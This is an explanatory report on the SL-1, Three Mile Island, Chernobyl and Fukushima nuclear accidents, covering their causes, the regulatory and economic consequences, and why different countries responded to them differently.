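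The board thought an accidental lift of this size extremely improbable unless the rod had stuck and then come free while someone was pulling hard. This is the most natural explanation given the state of the other rods, but the evidence of sticking is weaker for the central rod. Idaho National Laboratory, in a short summary, describes it as having a history of sticking, but Combustion Engineering counted 130 successful drops and one brief hesitation in the six months before the shutdown, the best record of the five rods.

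Atomic Insights' *What Caused the SL-1 Accident?* suggests that the men were exercising the rod on purpose, to loosen it after almost two weeks without movement. The superintendent's order of 20 December makes this plausible, but no witness or document confirms it. There is also a persistent story that one man raised the rod deliberately to cause an explosion. Crew members told investigators they knew that pulling out the central rod would start the reactor, and that they had talked of doing it if the Russians came. Those remarks don't show what the three men on duty intended, and the board found no evidence that they had departed from the usual procedure.

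The board held Combustion Engineering directly responsible for running a reactor whose condition should have made a prudent operator stop and review it. It also blamed the AEC's Idaho office and Washington headquarters, where nobody was clearly assigned to keep reviewing the reactor's safety.

SL-1 bypassed commercial licensing, but it was only partly rushed. The boron strips were used to get fuel sooner, and they later failed. Neglect explains the reactor's last months better than haste does. The board found no deadline behind the 1960 decision to keep running it, and the AEC had declined to give its development work high priority.

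### The stuck-rod rule and other changes

Immediately after the accident, the AEC surveyed all 47 licensed reactors in the country about their shutdown procedures and control equipment, and it tightened some licences. It also ordered the managers of its own reactors to review their shutdown margins and to allow maintenance only under fully qualified supervisors. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Aftermath* (2024) quotes a supervisor at the Idaho station who remembered two-page procedures growing into thick books. He said some reactors there stayed shut for two years, though they were not involved in the accident.

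In June 1961 AEC commissioner Robert Wilson told Congress that future designs would prevent a reactor from going critical when a single rod moved. He also wanted independent groups to review every AEC and licensed reactor periodically, which would have filled the gap that the board had found. Engineers call the first change the stuck-rod rule, which requires a reactor to stay shut down even with its most effective control rod stuck all the way out. Atomic Insights credits the SL-1 analysis with making all reactors follow the rule, which suggests that some already did. What Is Nuclear's *The SL-1 disaster* adds that later control rod drives limited rod speed.

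According to the board, SL-1 would have failed the rule at any time after its first start-up. The loss of boron therefore did not create the danger, though it probably reduced how far the rod had to be lifted. Both bodies that reviewed the design in 1958 approved it, so a full licence might not have removed the basic flaw. Continued inspection would have had a better chance of stopping the reactor in 1960, when the strips were breaking up and the rods were sticking.

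Opponents of commercial nuclear power used the accident immediately. The United Auto Workers was already asking the Supreme Court to stop the breeder reactor on Lake Erie, and its president, Walter Reuther, pointed out that this plant was 300 times larger than SL-1. The union lost the case. General Electric and Westinghouse had feared that the accident would set back public acceptance for years, but were surprised to see no immediate effect. Anti-nuclear books discussed the accident in the 1970s and 1980s.

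### What ended the Army programme

According to Idaho National Laboratory's history, the SL-1 explosion had no apparent effect on the Army's plans. The Army shut down its reactor in Greenland for a review of the control rods, but a month after the accident it trucked another prototype, the ML-1, to Idaho for testing. In 1963 work began on a floating reactor, the Sturgis, which first reached criticality in 1967 and supplied electricity to the Panama Canal Zone. The Army's training reactor at Fort Belvoir in Virginia ran until 1973, and the last class of operators graduated in 1977.

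The ML-1, which was meant to travel by truck with troops, failed for reasons unrelated to SL-1. It leaked, its welds failed, and it ran for only 664 hours before its last shutdown in May 1964. Engineers found that temperatures above 1,200°F had corroded its steel pipes. An economic analysis that year estimated that buying and running it for ten years would cost about ten times as much as a comparable diesel plant.

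Other Army reactors worked better and seemed likely to cost less than conventional plants over their lifetimes. But they cost far more to buy, and as the Vietnam War took up the budget, the Army chose equipment with a lower purchase price. The laboratory's history dates the cancellation to 1965. That can't apply to the whole programme, because the Sturgis and Fort Belvoir reactors ran after that year, so it probably refers to the mobile reactors.

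The accident may have done more harm to SL-1's reactor type. SL-1 was the only boiling-water reactor among the eight the programme built, and Tardiff judged that recovering it made no economic sense. Even so, the programme ended more than a decade after the accident, and cost and unreliable hardware explain its end better than a backlash does.

### The return to small reactors

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the military to have a reactor running at a base by 30 September 2028. The Army announced its programme, Janus, that October, according to Defense Daily's *Army Chooses Five Companies To Build Janus Reactors At Military Sites* (2026). On 26 August 2026 it awarded up to $2.2 billion to five vendors: Antares, BWXT, General Atomics, Radiant and Westinghouse. Each vendor has its own base, and the Army expects to end up with more than 20 reactors, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches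 agreement with private industry for nuclear micro-reactors* (2026).

The Army's motive for wanting small reactors has changed little since the 1950s. Jeff Waksman, a senior Army official, said in a briefing that diesel and other liquid fuels back up all of the Army's critical infrastructure, and that some Pacific islands depend on fuel from foreign ships (Military Times, *US Army taps 5 firms to build on-base microreactors*, 2026). He also raised a newer worry, that an enemy could attack the American electricity grid.

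Cost is still the weak point. Waksman told reporters that "nobody knows what these microreactors are going to cost", according to Federal News Network's *Army awards $2.2B in contracts for nuclear microreactors* (2026), though he argued that they could be worth having even at a higher cost than natural gas. The companies will own and run the reactors and will be paid only as they reach milestones. The Army can cancel later milestones without paying a termination fee, according to MeriTalk's *Army Selects 5 Vendors, 5 Sites for Janus Program*, so a failing design should be easier to drop than the ML-1 was.

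The Army will regulate the first reactor itself, outside the NRC's commercial licensing system, as the Department of Energy does with other new test reactors. The Army is also the customer, and its officials will have to decide whether a reactor is ready while working to a presidential deadline. Waksman expects to meet the deadline with at least one of the five designs and called the companies' schedules "aggressive but plausible".

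## Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, about half the core of a nuclear power reactor melted at the Three Mile Island plant, near Harrisburg in Pennsylvania. SL-1 had run outside the commercial licensing system, but this reactor, Unit 2, had both a construction permit and an operating licence, and was three months into commercial service. Nobody died, and very little radiation reached the public. American utilities had last ordered reactors the year before, and they ordered no more for over a quarter of a century. People still disagree about how much of that gap the accident caused.

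### How half the core melted

A pressurised-water reactor like Unit 2 keeps the water around its core under such high pressure that it cannot boil. Pumps drive this water through the core, where it picks up heat, and then through steam generators, where it boils water in a separate circuit to turn the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser is connected to the first circuit. It is partly full of water, with steam above that absorbs changes in pressure, and has a relief valve at the top.

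At about 4 a.m. the pumps feeding the second circuit stopped, and the turbine and reactor shut down automatically. Shutting down a reactor stops the chain reaction, but the fragments of split atoms keep decaying and giving off heat, so the core still needs cooling. Pressure rose in the first circuit and the relief valve opened, as designed. It should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open for two hours and 22 minutes while cooling water poured out.

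A light in the control room went out when the electric power that opened the valve went off. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but the light did not show the valve's actual position. Because the vessel was always full in normal operation, it had no gauge for the water level around the core, and the operators relied on the level in the pressurizer instead. This was usually a good guide, but now the leak was at the top of the pressurizer. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the circuit began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer. The pressurizer gauge therefore read high while the core was losing its water.

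Emergency pumps had started automatically. The operators saw the pressurizer filling up and worried that it would lose its steam cushion, so they cut the emergency flow. *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the industry, reports that 700 gallons a minute were then leaving through the stuck valve and more than 100 through another line, while only 50 were coming in. When the main coolant pumps started to vibrate, the operators turned those off too. The water sank below the top of the core, which overheated and melted. If the operators had left the emergency pumps running or closed a backup valve, the plant would have had only a minor breakdown.

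The hot metal around the fuel reacted with steam and produced hydrogen, which collected in a bubble at the top of the reactor vessel. Joseph Hendrie, the NRC's chairman, feared that the bubble might explode. After frightening headlines, the NRC worked out that the vessel held too little oxygen for an explosion. About 144,000 people left the area over five days, according to Walker and Wellock.

The containment held, and fewer than 20 of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 in the reactor escaped. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* puts the average dose to the two million people in the area at about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Researchers who followed the local population for two decades found no increase in cancer that they could attribute to the accident. Workers did not finish removing the fuel until January 1990. Cleanup, liability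 and litigation cost more than $4 billion in total, according to *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995).

### Had Unit 2 been rushed into service?

Unit 2 first reached criticality on 28 March 1978, exactly a year before the accident, and its owner declared it in commercial service on 30 December. The timing, so close to the end of the tax year, invited suspicion. The NRC (2024) lists in its public catalogue a report on the utility's decision to put Unit 2 into operation "to gain tax advantages despite history of malfunctions". The entry shows that someone made the charge but does not establish that it was true.

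Even if the owner did hurry for tax reasons, it is hard to name a check that waiting would have added. The industry already had the information it needed. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators had also cut back the emergency cooling. Their reactor was running at low power and they found the open valve after about twenty minutes, so the consequences were minor. According to Walker and Wellock, nobody had collected reports of such malfunctions and shared them with other plants.

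Regulators had also concentrated on a different accident, assuming that a serious loss of cooling water would most likely begin with a break in a large pipe. From January 1972 the AEC spent about 18 months hearing over 20,000 pages of evidence on emergency cooling systems, and it applied the resulting standards even to reactors it had already licensed, according to *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022). At Three Mile Island the emergency cooling started as designed, and the operators turned it down. A longer review of the same kind would probably have missed that possibility too.

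Unit 2 doesn't clearly count as rushed if that means skipping a known check to meet a date. The case that the industry as a whole rushed is stronger. Cooper (2012), in *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics, Fukushima Reignites the Never-Ending Debate*, describes utilities planning to grow within a couple of decades from a handful of small reactors with about one gigawatt of capacity to more than 250 with almost 200 gigawatts. Utilities were ordering very large plants before anyone had run one for long. Regulators approved these plants one by one, so the industry hurried but did not bypass approval.

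### What the NRC changed

The NRC stopped issuing operating licences while its staff dealt with the accident. It began allowing fuel loading and low-power tests again in February 1980, and that August it granted the first full-power licence since the accident, to North Anna 2 in Virginia. Unit 1, the undamaged reactor next door, had the longest stoppage. It was already shut down for refuelling when the accident happened, and the NRC did not let it restart until 1985. It then ran until 2019, and its owner now plans to reopen it.

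The NRC then adopted an action plan that required many backfits, or changes to existing plants. Rust and Rothwell list new control room instruments, changes to cooling systems, more inspections and reports, and stricter licensing and training. Utilities did most of the required work between 1980 and 1983. The NRC also required better relief valves, better backup feedwater systems, and automatic shutdown in more situations. Because the operators had made the accident much worse, the agency introduced tougher operator exams, required more simulator practice, and reviewed how control rooms displayed information.

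Some of these changes were already under way. In 1974 the AEC tried out resident inspectors, who work full time at one plant, at two sites, and the NRC extended the scheme in 1977. After the accident, the NRC put at least two at every plant. By the early 1980s inspection hours had doubled, but the number of inspection procedures had more than doubled, so the inspectors struggled to finish their work on schedule.

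The utilities set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. They had a strong interest in policing one another, since a meltdown at one company's plant had put every other company's reactors under suspicion. They also used the institute to share reports of faults. Such reports might have warned the crew at Unit 2 if they had been shared before the accident.

The evacuation rule was the one opponents could use most effectively. The confusion around Harrisburg had shown how little anyone had prepared, and Congress pressed the NRC to act. Each utility now had to work with state and local authorities on a plan to evacuate everyone within ten miles of its plant. The NRC could not make those authorities take part, so a state that opposed a reactor could refuse.

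New York refused to take part in emergency planning for Shoreham, a finished plant on Long Island whose construction permit dated from 1973. Governor Mario Cuomo said the island could not be evacuated in time. The NRC granted a low-power licence anyway, but in return for concessions from the state, the utility eventually agreed never to operate the plant. Massachusetts used the same tactic against Seabrook, just over its border in New Hampshire. In 1988 the NRC adopted a "realism rule", which assumed that state and local governments would do their best in a real emergency, whatever they had said beforehand. This let the NRC judge the utility's own plan, and Seabrook got its licence in 1990.

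### What the new rules cost plants already running

Rust and Rothwell treated the accident as a natural experiment, an event sudden enough to allow a before-and-after comparison. They used the NRC's monthly records to compare plant operation in 1975–79 and 1984–93. They left out the years in between, when utilities were still installing backfits and did not know how strict the NRC would be.

In Rust and Rothwell's model, a plant's owner decides each month whether to run the reactor, stop it for refuelling and maintenance, or close it for good. Running longer between refuellings earns more but makes a breakdown more likely. Rust and Rothwell assumed that owners were maximising profit, and used the owners' actual choices to estimate the profits that would explain them. Owners had stretched the planned gap between refuellings from 12 months to 18, which was also the best choice in the model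 under the new regime. Rust and Rothwell estimated that existing plants had lost over 90% of the profit their owners could have expected from running them. The owners still had reason to keep them open, since they had already paid for construction and closing a plant is expensive.

The 90% figure was estimated from the utilities' behaviour, not their accounts, and NRC rules explain only part of it. The state commissions that set electricity prices had become less willing to let utilities pass rising costs on to customers. Rust and Rothwell count this as an effect of the accident, though the commissions may also have been reacting to years of cost overruns. Fossil fuel prices were falling too. Every US reactor came under the new regime at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

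### Why utilities stopped building

Utilities stopped building reactors because they were expensive to build, not because they were expensive to run. In 1990, by Rust and Rothwell's figures, electricity from the median nuclear plant cost 4.69 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 2.76 cents from the median coal plant. Without construction and other capital costs, the nuclear plant was cheaper, at 1.81 cents compared with 2.25.

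Two New England plants show how far that price rose. Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts cost about $39 million for 175 megawatts, roughly $220 per kilowatt. Its owners applied for a construction permit in 1956 and received an operating licence in 1960, without protest. Seabrook's owners applied in 1973, waited 17 years for their operating licence, and spent over $6 billion on 1,150 megawatts, more than $5,200 per kilowatt. General prices rose a little more than fourfold over those thirty years, so after inflation Seabrook cost about five times as much per kilowatt, although engineers had expected larger plants to be cheaper by that measure.

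Seabrook was an extreme case, but Cooper says the last reactors built cost ten times the initial estimates. He thinks manufacturers had underestimated costs from the start and overestimated the savings from building bigger reactors and from experience.

Much of the trouble started years before the accident. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the AEC had to prepare its own environmental impact statement for each reactor and could not consider radiation alone. Reactor licensing stopped for 18 months. According to Benson, construction permit reviews averaged 14 months for permits issued before the ruling, 40 months for applications pending at the time, and 33 months for those filed afterwards. Reviews had already begun to lengthen in the late 1960s, when opponents started to contest licences routinely.

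Benson also describes a 1979 study in which Cohen sorted the objections opponents raised at these hearings. Objections about accidents were associated with a delay of about 11 months, while purely procedural ones made no measurable difference. Cohen concluded that the regulators' own doubts about safety had caused most of the delay.

Utilities were also under financial pressure. Electricity demand had doubled about every ten years until the oil crisis of 1973, then grew much more slowly, so utilities found that they had ordered more plants than they needed. High interest rates hurt nuclear plants more than most other plants, because a reactor can take ten years to build. Cooper reports that by 1978 utilities had cancelled more reactor capacity than they had completed. According to Tomain and Dowd Burton's *Nuclear Transition* (1987), they eventually cancelled every reactor ordered since 1974.

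Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, still blame the accident for most of the loss, though they accept that about 40% of cancellations came before it. Utilities had abandoned only three reactors during construction before 1979, then abandoned 32 between 1980 and 1984. Abandoning a half-built plant costs much more than dropping a plan, so the increase is good evidence that something changed. But American interest rates also reached their highest level of the century around 1981, just as those owners were borrowing to finish their plants.

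Poberejsky and Gex then use a synthetic control, which compares the United States with a composite of other countries' reactor programmes. They estimate that without the accident the country would have 200 more reactors today, for a total of about 300, but utilities had never planned more than about 250. Because reactors take years to build, the drop in orders in the mid-1970s would have shrunk the fleet after 1979 even without the meltdown. They also expect that reactors would have become about three times as powerful, though countries that kept building never made any that large. They say the United States licensed no new plants for 30 years, but the NRC gave full-power licences to more than 40 reactors in the nine years after North Anna 2.

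Cooper ran a regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors, on 251 planned or completed reactors. Stricter safety rules were the most consistent factor, and were associated with a lower chance of completion, longer construction and higher cost. Faster growth in demand made completion more likely, and higher interest rates made plants more expensive. Reactors were less likely to be finished after the accident, even allowing for these other factors. Because the number of rules grew throughout the 1970s, their effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that was getting worse at the same time.

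Supporters and opponents of nuclear power can both use this result. Supporters take it to show that regulators priced reactors out of the market. Cooper, who is sceptical of nuclear economics, thinks the rules addressed real hazards and that safe reactors cost more than the industry had promised. He also disputes that slow demand was to blame, because in the 1970s and 1980s utilities added more fossil-fuel capacity than the nuclear capacity they cancelled, which shows they still wanted new power stations.

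Other countries' experience doesn't settle the question either. France built dozens of reactors to a few standard designs, under a single state-owned utility and with no court case like Calvert Cliffs. Its costs rose, but much less than American costs. South Korea reported falling costs from building similar reactors one after another. Some analysts conclude that costs depend on how a country organises its building programme. Critics object that the Korean figures came from the industry itself, and that such comparisons usually leave out interest during construction, and so miss much of the cost of delay.

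Utilities placed their last reactor orders before the accident, so it cannot have caused them to stop ordering. It probably caused them to cancel some half-built plants and added to the cost of others, and it may have helped keep them from ordering again when interest rates fell. Pollsters found for the first time that more Americans opposed building new reactors than supported it, although most did not want to close the existing ones.

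### Whether reactors became safer and more productive

Existing reactors ran better after 1979 on most measures:

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per plant | 7.4 (1980) | 1.6 (1990) | Rust and Rothwell |
| Average time between unplanned outages | 26 days (before the accident) | 53 days (after) | Rust and Rothwell |
| Output as a share of the maximum possible | about 60% (until 1985) | 90% (2000) | Poberejsky and Gex |

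Plants that had been the least reliable improved most, and most of the improvement came several years after the accident. This would fit rules that took time to work, but it also fits an industry learning to run big reactors. Rust and Rothwell admit they cannot separate the two explanations. They also found that plants spent a larger share of their time in forced outages after the accident, because the outages lasted longer.

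After controlling for reactor design, age, and economic and political conditions, Benson found that a 1% longer review for an operating licence was associated with about 0.4% fewer reported safety incidents per month once the plant was running. He says his method can't prove that the longer review caused the better record. The incidents were also minor.

It is even harder to tell whether the rules prevented another meltdown. In 1986 the NRC estimated a 12% chance of a severe accident at an American plant over the next 20 years. None happened, but if the estimate was right, that was the likely outcome anyway.

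### The easing of the 1990s

Federal officials had been trying to simplify licensing while tightening safety standards, according to *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*. By the end of the 1980s the NRC had designed a single-step licence to replace the two-step system of 1954. A company would submit an essentially complete design at the start, which should mean fewer backfits during construction. No utility was ordering reactors, so the new process went unused for years.

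Operating plants gained more from the NRC's changes in the 1990s. In 1991 the agency approved rules that let owners seek 20 more years on top of a reactor's original 40, and in 1998 Calvert Cliffs, the plant at the centre of the 1971 ruling, was the first to apply. In 1994 consultants working for the industry's lobby group called the agency's approach "negative and punitive" and warned that it was pricing nuclear power out of the market. Ivan Selin, then the NRC's chairman, had some sympathy and said the agency might be imposing higher costs than safety justified. The NRC turned to probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely each chain of failures is, so that inspectors could focus on the most likely and most serious ones. In 1995 the commissioners adopted a policy of using it to lift "unnecessary burdens" from plant owners.

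Regulators began cautiously loosening the rules long before the NRC's current rewrite. In 1997 they still made Westinghouse include a containment spray, a system for cooling the building after an accident, in a new design, although risk calculations showed the plant was safe enough without one. Some rules were still getting stricter. The agency cut the yearly radiation limit for the public from 500 millirem to 100, and in 1991 imposed a maintenance rule over the industry's objections. In 1990 it proposed to stop regulating materials that exposed people to no more than 1 millirem a year, about the average dose from the accident around Three Mile Island. At public meetings people called for the commissioners to resign or face criminal charges, and the NRC shelved the plan.

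## Why countries reacted differently to Chernobyl and Fukushima

The effect of Three Mile Island is hard to measure because American utilities had stopped ordering reactors before the accident. The effects of Chernobyl and Fukushima are easier to study because about thirty countries had reactors, and all of them heard of each accident within days. These countries reacted very differently. After Chernobyl, Italy closed its nuclear plants and Japan kept building them. After Fukushima, Japan shut down all its reactors, while Britain went on to approve a new plant.

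### The test at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, Reactor 4 of the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test. If the station lost its outside electricity, the diesel generators needed 30 to 50 seconds to take over, and engineers wanted to know whether the turbine, still spinning after a shutdown, could power the cooling pumps until then. The reactor had been running since 1984 without ever passing this test, according to Straight Arrow News' *40 years after Chernobyl, the US pushes nuclear power once again*. Many accounts add that managers signed the unit off on the last day of 1983 to meet that year's plan. If so, they skipped a known check to meet a deadline. Passing the test in 1984 would have made the 1986 test unnecessary, but it would not have fixed the fault in the reactor's design.

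In most reactors, water carries heat away and also slows neutrons down, which makes them much better at splitting uranium. If the water boils away, the chain reaction weakens. Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet type that slows neutrons with graphite. Their water mainly absorbed neutrons, so the chain reaction sped up when the water turned to steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, and in an RBMK it is most dangerous at low power.

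Operators began reducing power on 25 April, but grid controllers in Kiev needed the electricity and asked them to hold the reactor at half power for most of the day. Meanwhile xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, built up in the fuel. When the crew resumed the reduction late that night, power collapsed to about 1% of normal. Instead of shutting the reactor down, as they should have, they pulled out almost all of its control rods, which raised the power to only 200 megawatts of heat, although RBMKs were known to be unstable below 700. They also disabled automatic shutdown signals.

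Once the test began, the pumps slowed, the water boiled and the power surged. An operator pressed the emergency button, but the control rods had graphite ends that at first added to the reaction. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) puts the peak at about 100 times the planned power. Explosions blew the cover off the reactor, and its graphite burned for ten days. The reactor had no containment to hold the fallout because it was so tall that a concrete one would have doubled the cost.

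Soviet engineers had known about the weakness in the control rods since 1983. The authorities kept it from the operators (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Chernobyl's official death toll is 31, and the authorities moved more than 300,000 people out of contaminated areas.

The Soviet Union kept its other RBMKs but modified them, adding more absorbers and a faster shutdown system, and it banned continuous running below 700 megawatts. Western regulators had no RBMKs to fix. The NRC concluded in 1989 that the same accident could not happen in the United States, and it made no major rule changes. Western countries that reacted strongly were responding to the danger of nuclear power in general, since their own plants did not share the fault.

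### The wave at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan. The reactors running at the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down automatically, and when the grid failed, the diesel generators started as designed. About an hour later a tsunami some 14 metres high reached the plant. Its buildings stood 10 metres above the sea, and its defences were designed for 5.7 metres. The water knocked out the generators. A reactor still produces about 6% of its full heat just after shutdown and 1% after a day, and without power the staff could not keep the cores cool. Three cores melted and gave off hydrogen, as at Three Mile Island, but this time the hydrogen exploded.

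Rushed new technology did not cause the Fukushima accident, since the damaged reactors dated from the 1970s. During construction, Japanese engineers worried that the generators sat too low, but the owner, TEPCO, kept to the drawings of the American designer, General Electric. In 2008 TEPCO's own staff calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, and managers asked for further study instead of building a higher wall. Fukushima therefore provides little evidence about the risks of skipping certification for a new machine, but it does show how far a backlash can go.

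### Seven responses

| Country | After Chernobyl | After Fukushima, up to 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Held a referendum in 1987 and closed its last plants by 1990 | Voters rejected plans for new plants in 2011 |
| Sweden | Kept its 1980 phaseout decision but did not speed it up | Kept its 2010 decision to allow replacement reactors |
| France | Finished its building programme in the 1990s | Passed a law in 2015 to cut nuclear's share of electricity from about 75% to 50% by 2025 |
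| Britain | Approved the Sizewell B reactor in 1987, then dropped plans for more in 1989 | Approved Hinkley Point C in 2016 |
| Switzerland | Voters froze new building for ten years in 1990 but rejected a phaseout | Voters rejected fixed closing dates in 2016 and banned new plants in 2017 |
| Japan | Kept building | Stopped every reactor |
| South Korea | Kept building | Kept building until a new president announced a gradual phaseout in 2017 |

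Only Italy and Japan stopped all their reactors. Italy's government decided to close its plants for good, while Japan's reactors stayed off for years without such a decision.

### How Japan's reactors stayed off

Japanese reactors have to stop about every 13 months for inspection. By custom, a utility then seeks the agreement of the prefecture's governor and the nearest town before restarting. Of Japan's 54 reactors, 37 were running when the tsunami struck. After the accident the government demanded extra safety checks and local leaders withheld their agreement, so each reactor that stopped for inspection stayed off. The last one stopped in May 2012. Two reactors at Ohi ran again from July 2012 to September 2013, and then the country had no reactors running until August 2015.

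Japan's new Nuclear Regulation Authority took over in September 2012. The previous regulator had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, a conflict of interest much like the AEC's. The new authority's standards, which took effect in July 2013, required utilities to reassess the worst earthquake and tsunami each site might face and build defences to match. Utilities also needed backup power and cooling that a single flood couldn't knock out together, and they had to make preparations for a meltdown, which the old rules had left largely to their discretion. A reactor could run for 40 years, with one possible extension of up to 20, a limit Japan has since loosened.

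The authority applied all this to existing plants and did not let a reactor restart until it had passed. After Three Mile Island, the NRC let most plants keep running while their owners installed the backfits. This probably explains much of why Japan's stoppage lasted so much longer than the few difficult years in the United States. Passing did not always keep a reactor running. In March 2016 a district court ordered a reactor at Takahama to shut down weeks after it had restarted under the new standards, and a higher court took a year to overturn the order.

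By February 2018, only five of Japan's reactors were running, nine more were preparing to restart and 28 remained closed, according to the introduction to *Dynamic linear modeling of monthly electricity demand in Japan*, a study of how much electricity people saved.

### Deaths from costlier electricity

Japanese power companies replaced the lost nuclear output mostly with imported fossil fuel, at a cost of about 3.1 trillion yen a year, or 0.65% of national income. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, tried to estimate how many people died because electricity became more expensive. Prices rose by different amounts across regions because some had relied on reactors more than others. From January 2011 to December 2014, household prices rose 38% in the Tokyo region, where reactors had supplied 28% of electricity, and 14% in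 Okinawa, which had no nuclear power.

Neidell and colleagues compared monthly electricity spending, temperatures and deaths in 21 large Japanese cities from 2007 to 2014, allowing for each city's normal seasons and for nationwide changes. They found that when prices rose 10%, households used about 3% less electricity, and that they cut back more in winter than in summer. Most Japanese homes heat with electric air conditioners, and freezing weather became deadlier as electricity prices rose.

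Neidell and colleagues estimate that freezing temperatures killed about 1,680 people a year in these cities after the accident. They attribute 320 of those deaths each year to higher electricity prices, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. Because the cities hold 28% of Japan's population, the researchers scale this up to more than 4,500 deaths nationwide. They conclude that higher electricity prices killed more people than the accident did.

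This conclusion depends on scaling the estimate for the cities up to the whole country. Neidell and colleagues cite a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation and a newspaper count of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation, which together slightly exceed the 1,280 deaths they estimate for the cities. The national figure assumes that people elsewhere faced the same temperatures and responded the same way. It also attributes the whole price rise to the shutdown, although prices rose in Okinawa too, at a time when oil was expensive. On the other hand, it leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution. The comparison with the accident appears in the abstract of the first version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), but only in the body of the published article.

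He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, attribute the deaths instead to the government's electricity-saving campaigns. To avoid blackouts, the government set saving targets that varied by region, and He and Tanaka used those differences to measure the campaigns' effect. They found that more people died, particularly on very hot days, because people used less air conditioning, as the government had encouraged. Price was not the main reason people cut back. Neidell and colleagues, by contrast, had found no significant effect on hot days.

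eceee's *Energy saving policies could put lives at risk as global heating intensifies* reports that He and Tanaka estimated 7,710 early deaths a year, about 60% of them in summer. That is almost seven times the yearly rate implied by Neidell and colleagues' national figure. Both studies suggest that the shutdown led to deaths, but if He and Tanaka are right, the government could have prevented many of them with better advice, even with every reactor off. Neither study accounts for the possibility that the shutdown prevented a second accident.

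### How much building Chernobyl prevented

Csereklyei tried to measure Chernobyl's effect on reactor building in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. She predicted the logarithm of the capacity on which each country began construction each year, using the previous year's figure, the previous year's energy use, and markers for the years in which an accident might still have had an effect. Since she didn't know how long each effect lasted, she tried every combination of durations for three accidents, 30,504 per country, and kept the one that fitted best.

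Chernobyl clearly reduced new nuclear capacity worldwide, while Three Mile Island had no effect outside the United States. Csereklyei reports that without Chernobyl, countries would have started 82% more capacity a year over the affected period. She gets this figure by reading a coefficient of −0.82 directly as a percentage, which works only for small coefficients. The exact conversion is e^0.82 ≈ 2.27, or about 127% more. When she allowed for a general decline over time, the coefficient shrank to −0.54, or about 72% more.

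These percentages are all imprecise. In most years most countries started no reactors, and she had to enter those years as one megawatt because zero has no logarithm. She also chose the durations that fit best and then tested them on the same data, which makes the effect look more certain than it is.

Her results for single countries are harder to believe, and she advises caution with them. The largest negative effect is in France, which by the mid-1980s got about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors and had little need for more. Italy, which gave up nuclear power, shows no significant effect, because she measured new construction, not closures. She found no link between how long the effect lasted and how far a country's capital was from Chernobyl.

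*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary paper by Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), compared yearly growth in the number of operating reactors in 34 countries before and after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. In the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, growth fell by between 0.7 and 1.2 reactors per country per year, depending on the statistical controls. In the other 19, it fell by at most 0.3.

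Chernobyl is a less convincing explanation for the fall because the fall began immediately. As with Three Mile Island, most of the reactors due to open in the following years had been ordered long before the accident, and construction starts worldwide had been falling since 1977. An accident in 1986 could delay or stop plants under construction, but it couldn't reduce earlier orders. The paper's largest claim, which Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* quotes, is that the world has 389 fewer reactors because of Chernobyl. That is more than were operating in 1985, and it assumes that the earlier growth would have continued for 38 years. Makarin and colleagues also estimate that the resulting air pollution caused the loss of 318 million years of life, but warn readers not to take the number literally.

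They argue that coal, oil and gas interests exploited the fear of nuclear power. Before Chernobyl, donations from fossil-fuel companies did not make members of the US Congress more likely to vote against nuclear power, but afterwards they were linked to more anti-nuclear votes. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions made more anti-nuclear speeches after the accident, though they did not speak more about other public safety issues. This is good evidence about politicians, but it explains less about reactor building, since American utilities had stopped ordering reactors eight years before Chernobyl and the British government approved Sizewell B within a year of it. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* also treats the accident as only one of several causes of the industry's decline.

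### Which explanations fit

Referendum results didn't settle nuclear policy, although referendums are the most visible difference between countries. Italy's 1987 questions covered narrower matters than closing plants, such as the government's power to override local objections to a site, but politicians chose to treat the result as a rejection of nuclear power. Sweden's government called its referendum after Three Mile Island, and parliament then set 2010 as the date for closing the country's reactors. But the government let utilities load fuel into new reactors, and after Chernobyl it did not bring the date forward despite strong public pressure. Most Swedish reactors were still running in 2010.

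Csereklyei cites the political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt, who concluded that Sweden would not have held the vote without Three Mile Island, but that short-term party interests were a major reason for calling it. In Italy, too, party politics played a large part. The Greens won only about 2.5% of the vote in 1987, and the Socialists, a partner in the governing coalition, had more influence when they turned against nuclear power. France's 2015 target came from a deal between the Socialists and the Greens before the 2012 elections, and in late 2017 the government admitted that it would miss the date. Small anti-nuclear parties can win promises when a larger party needs their support, but those promises may not last.

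State ownership can help a government keep nuclear power or abandon it. France's state-owned utility kept its reactors, but Italy's government could tell its own state-owned utility to stop. Britain dropped its plans for further reactors in 1989, when it was preparing to sell its electricity industry and private investors wouldn't accept the costs. Japan's utilities were private companies, and they kept building after Chernobyl under a government that wanted them to.

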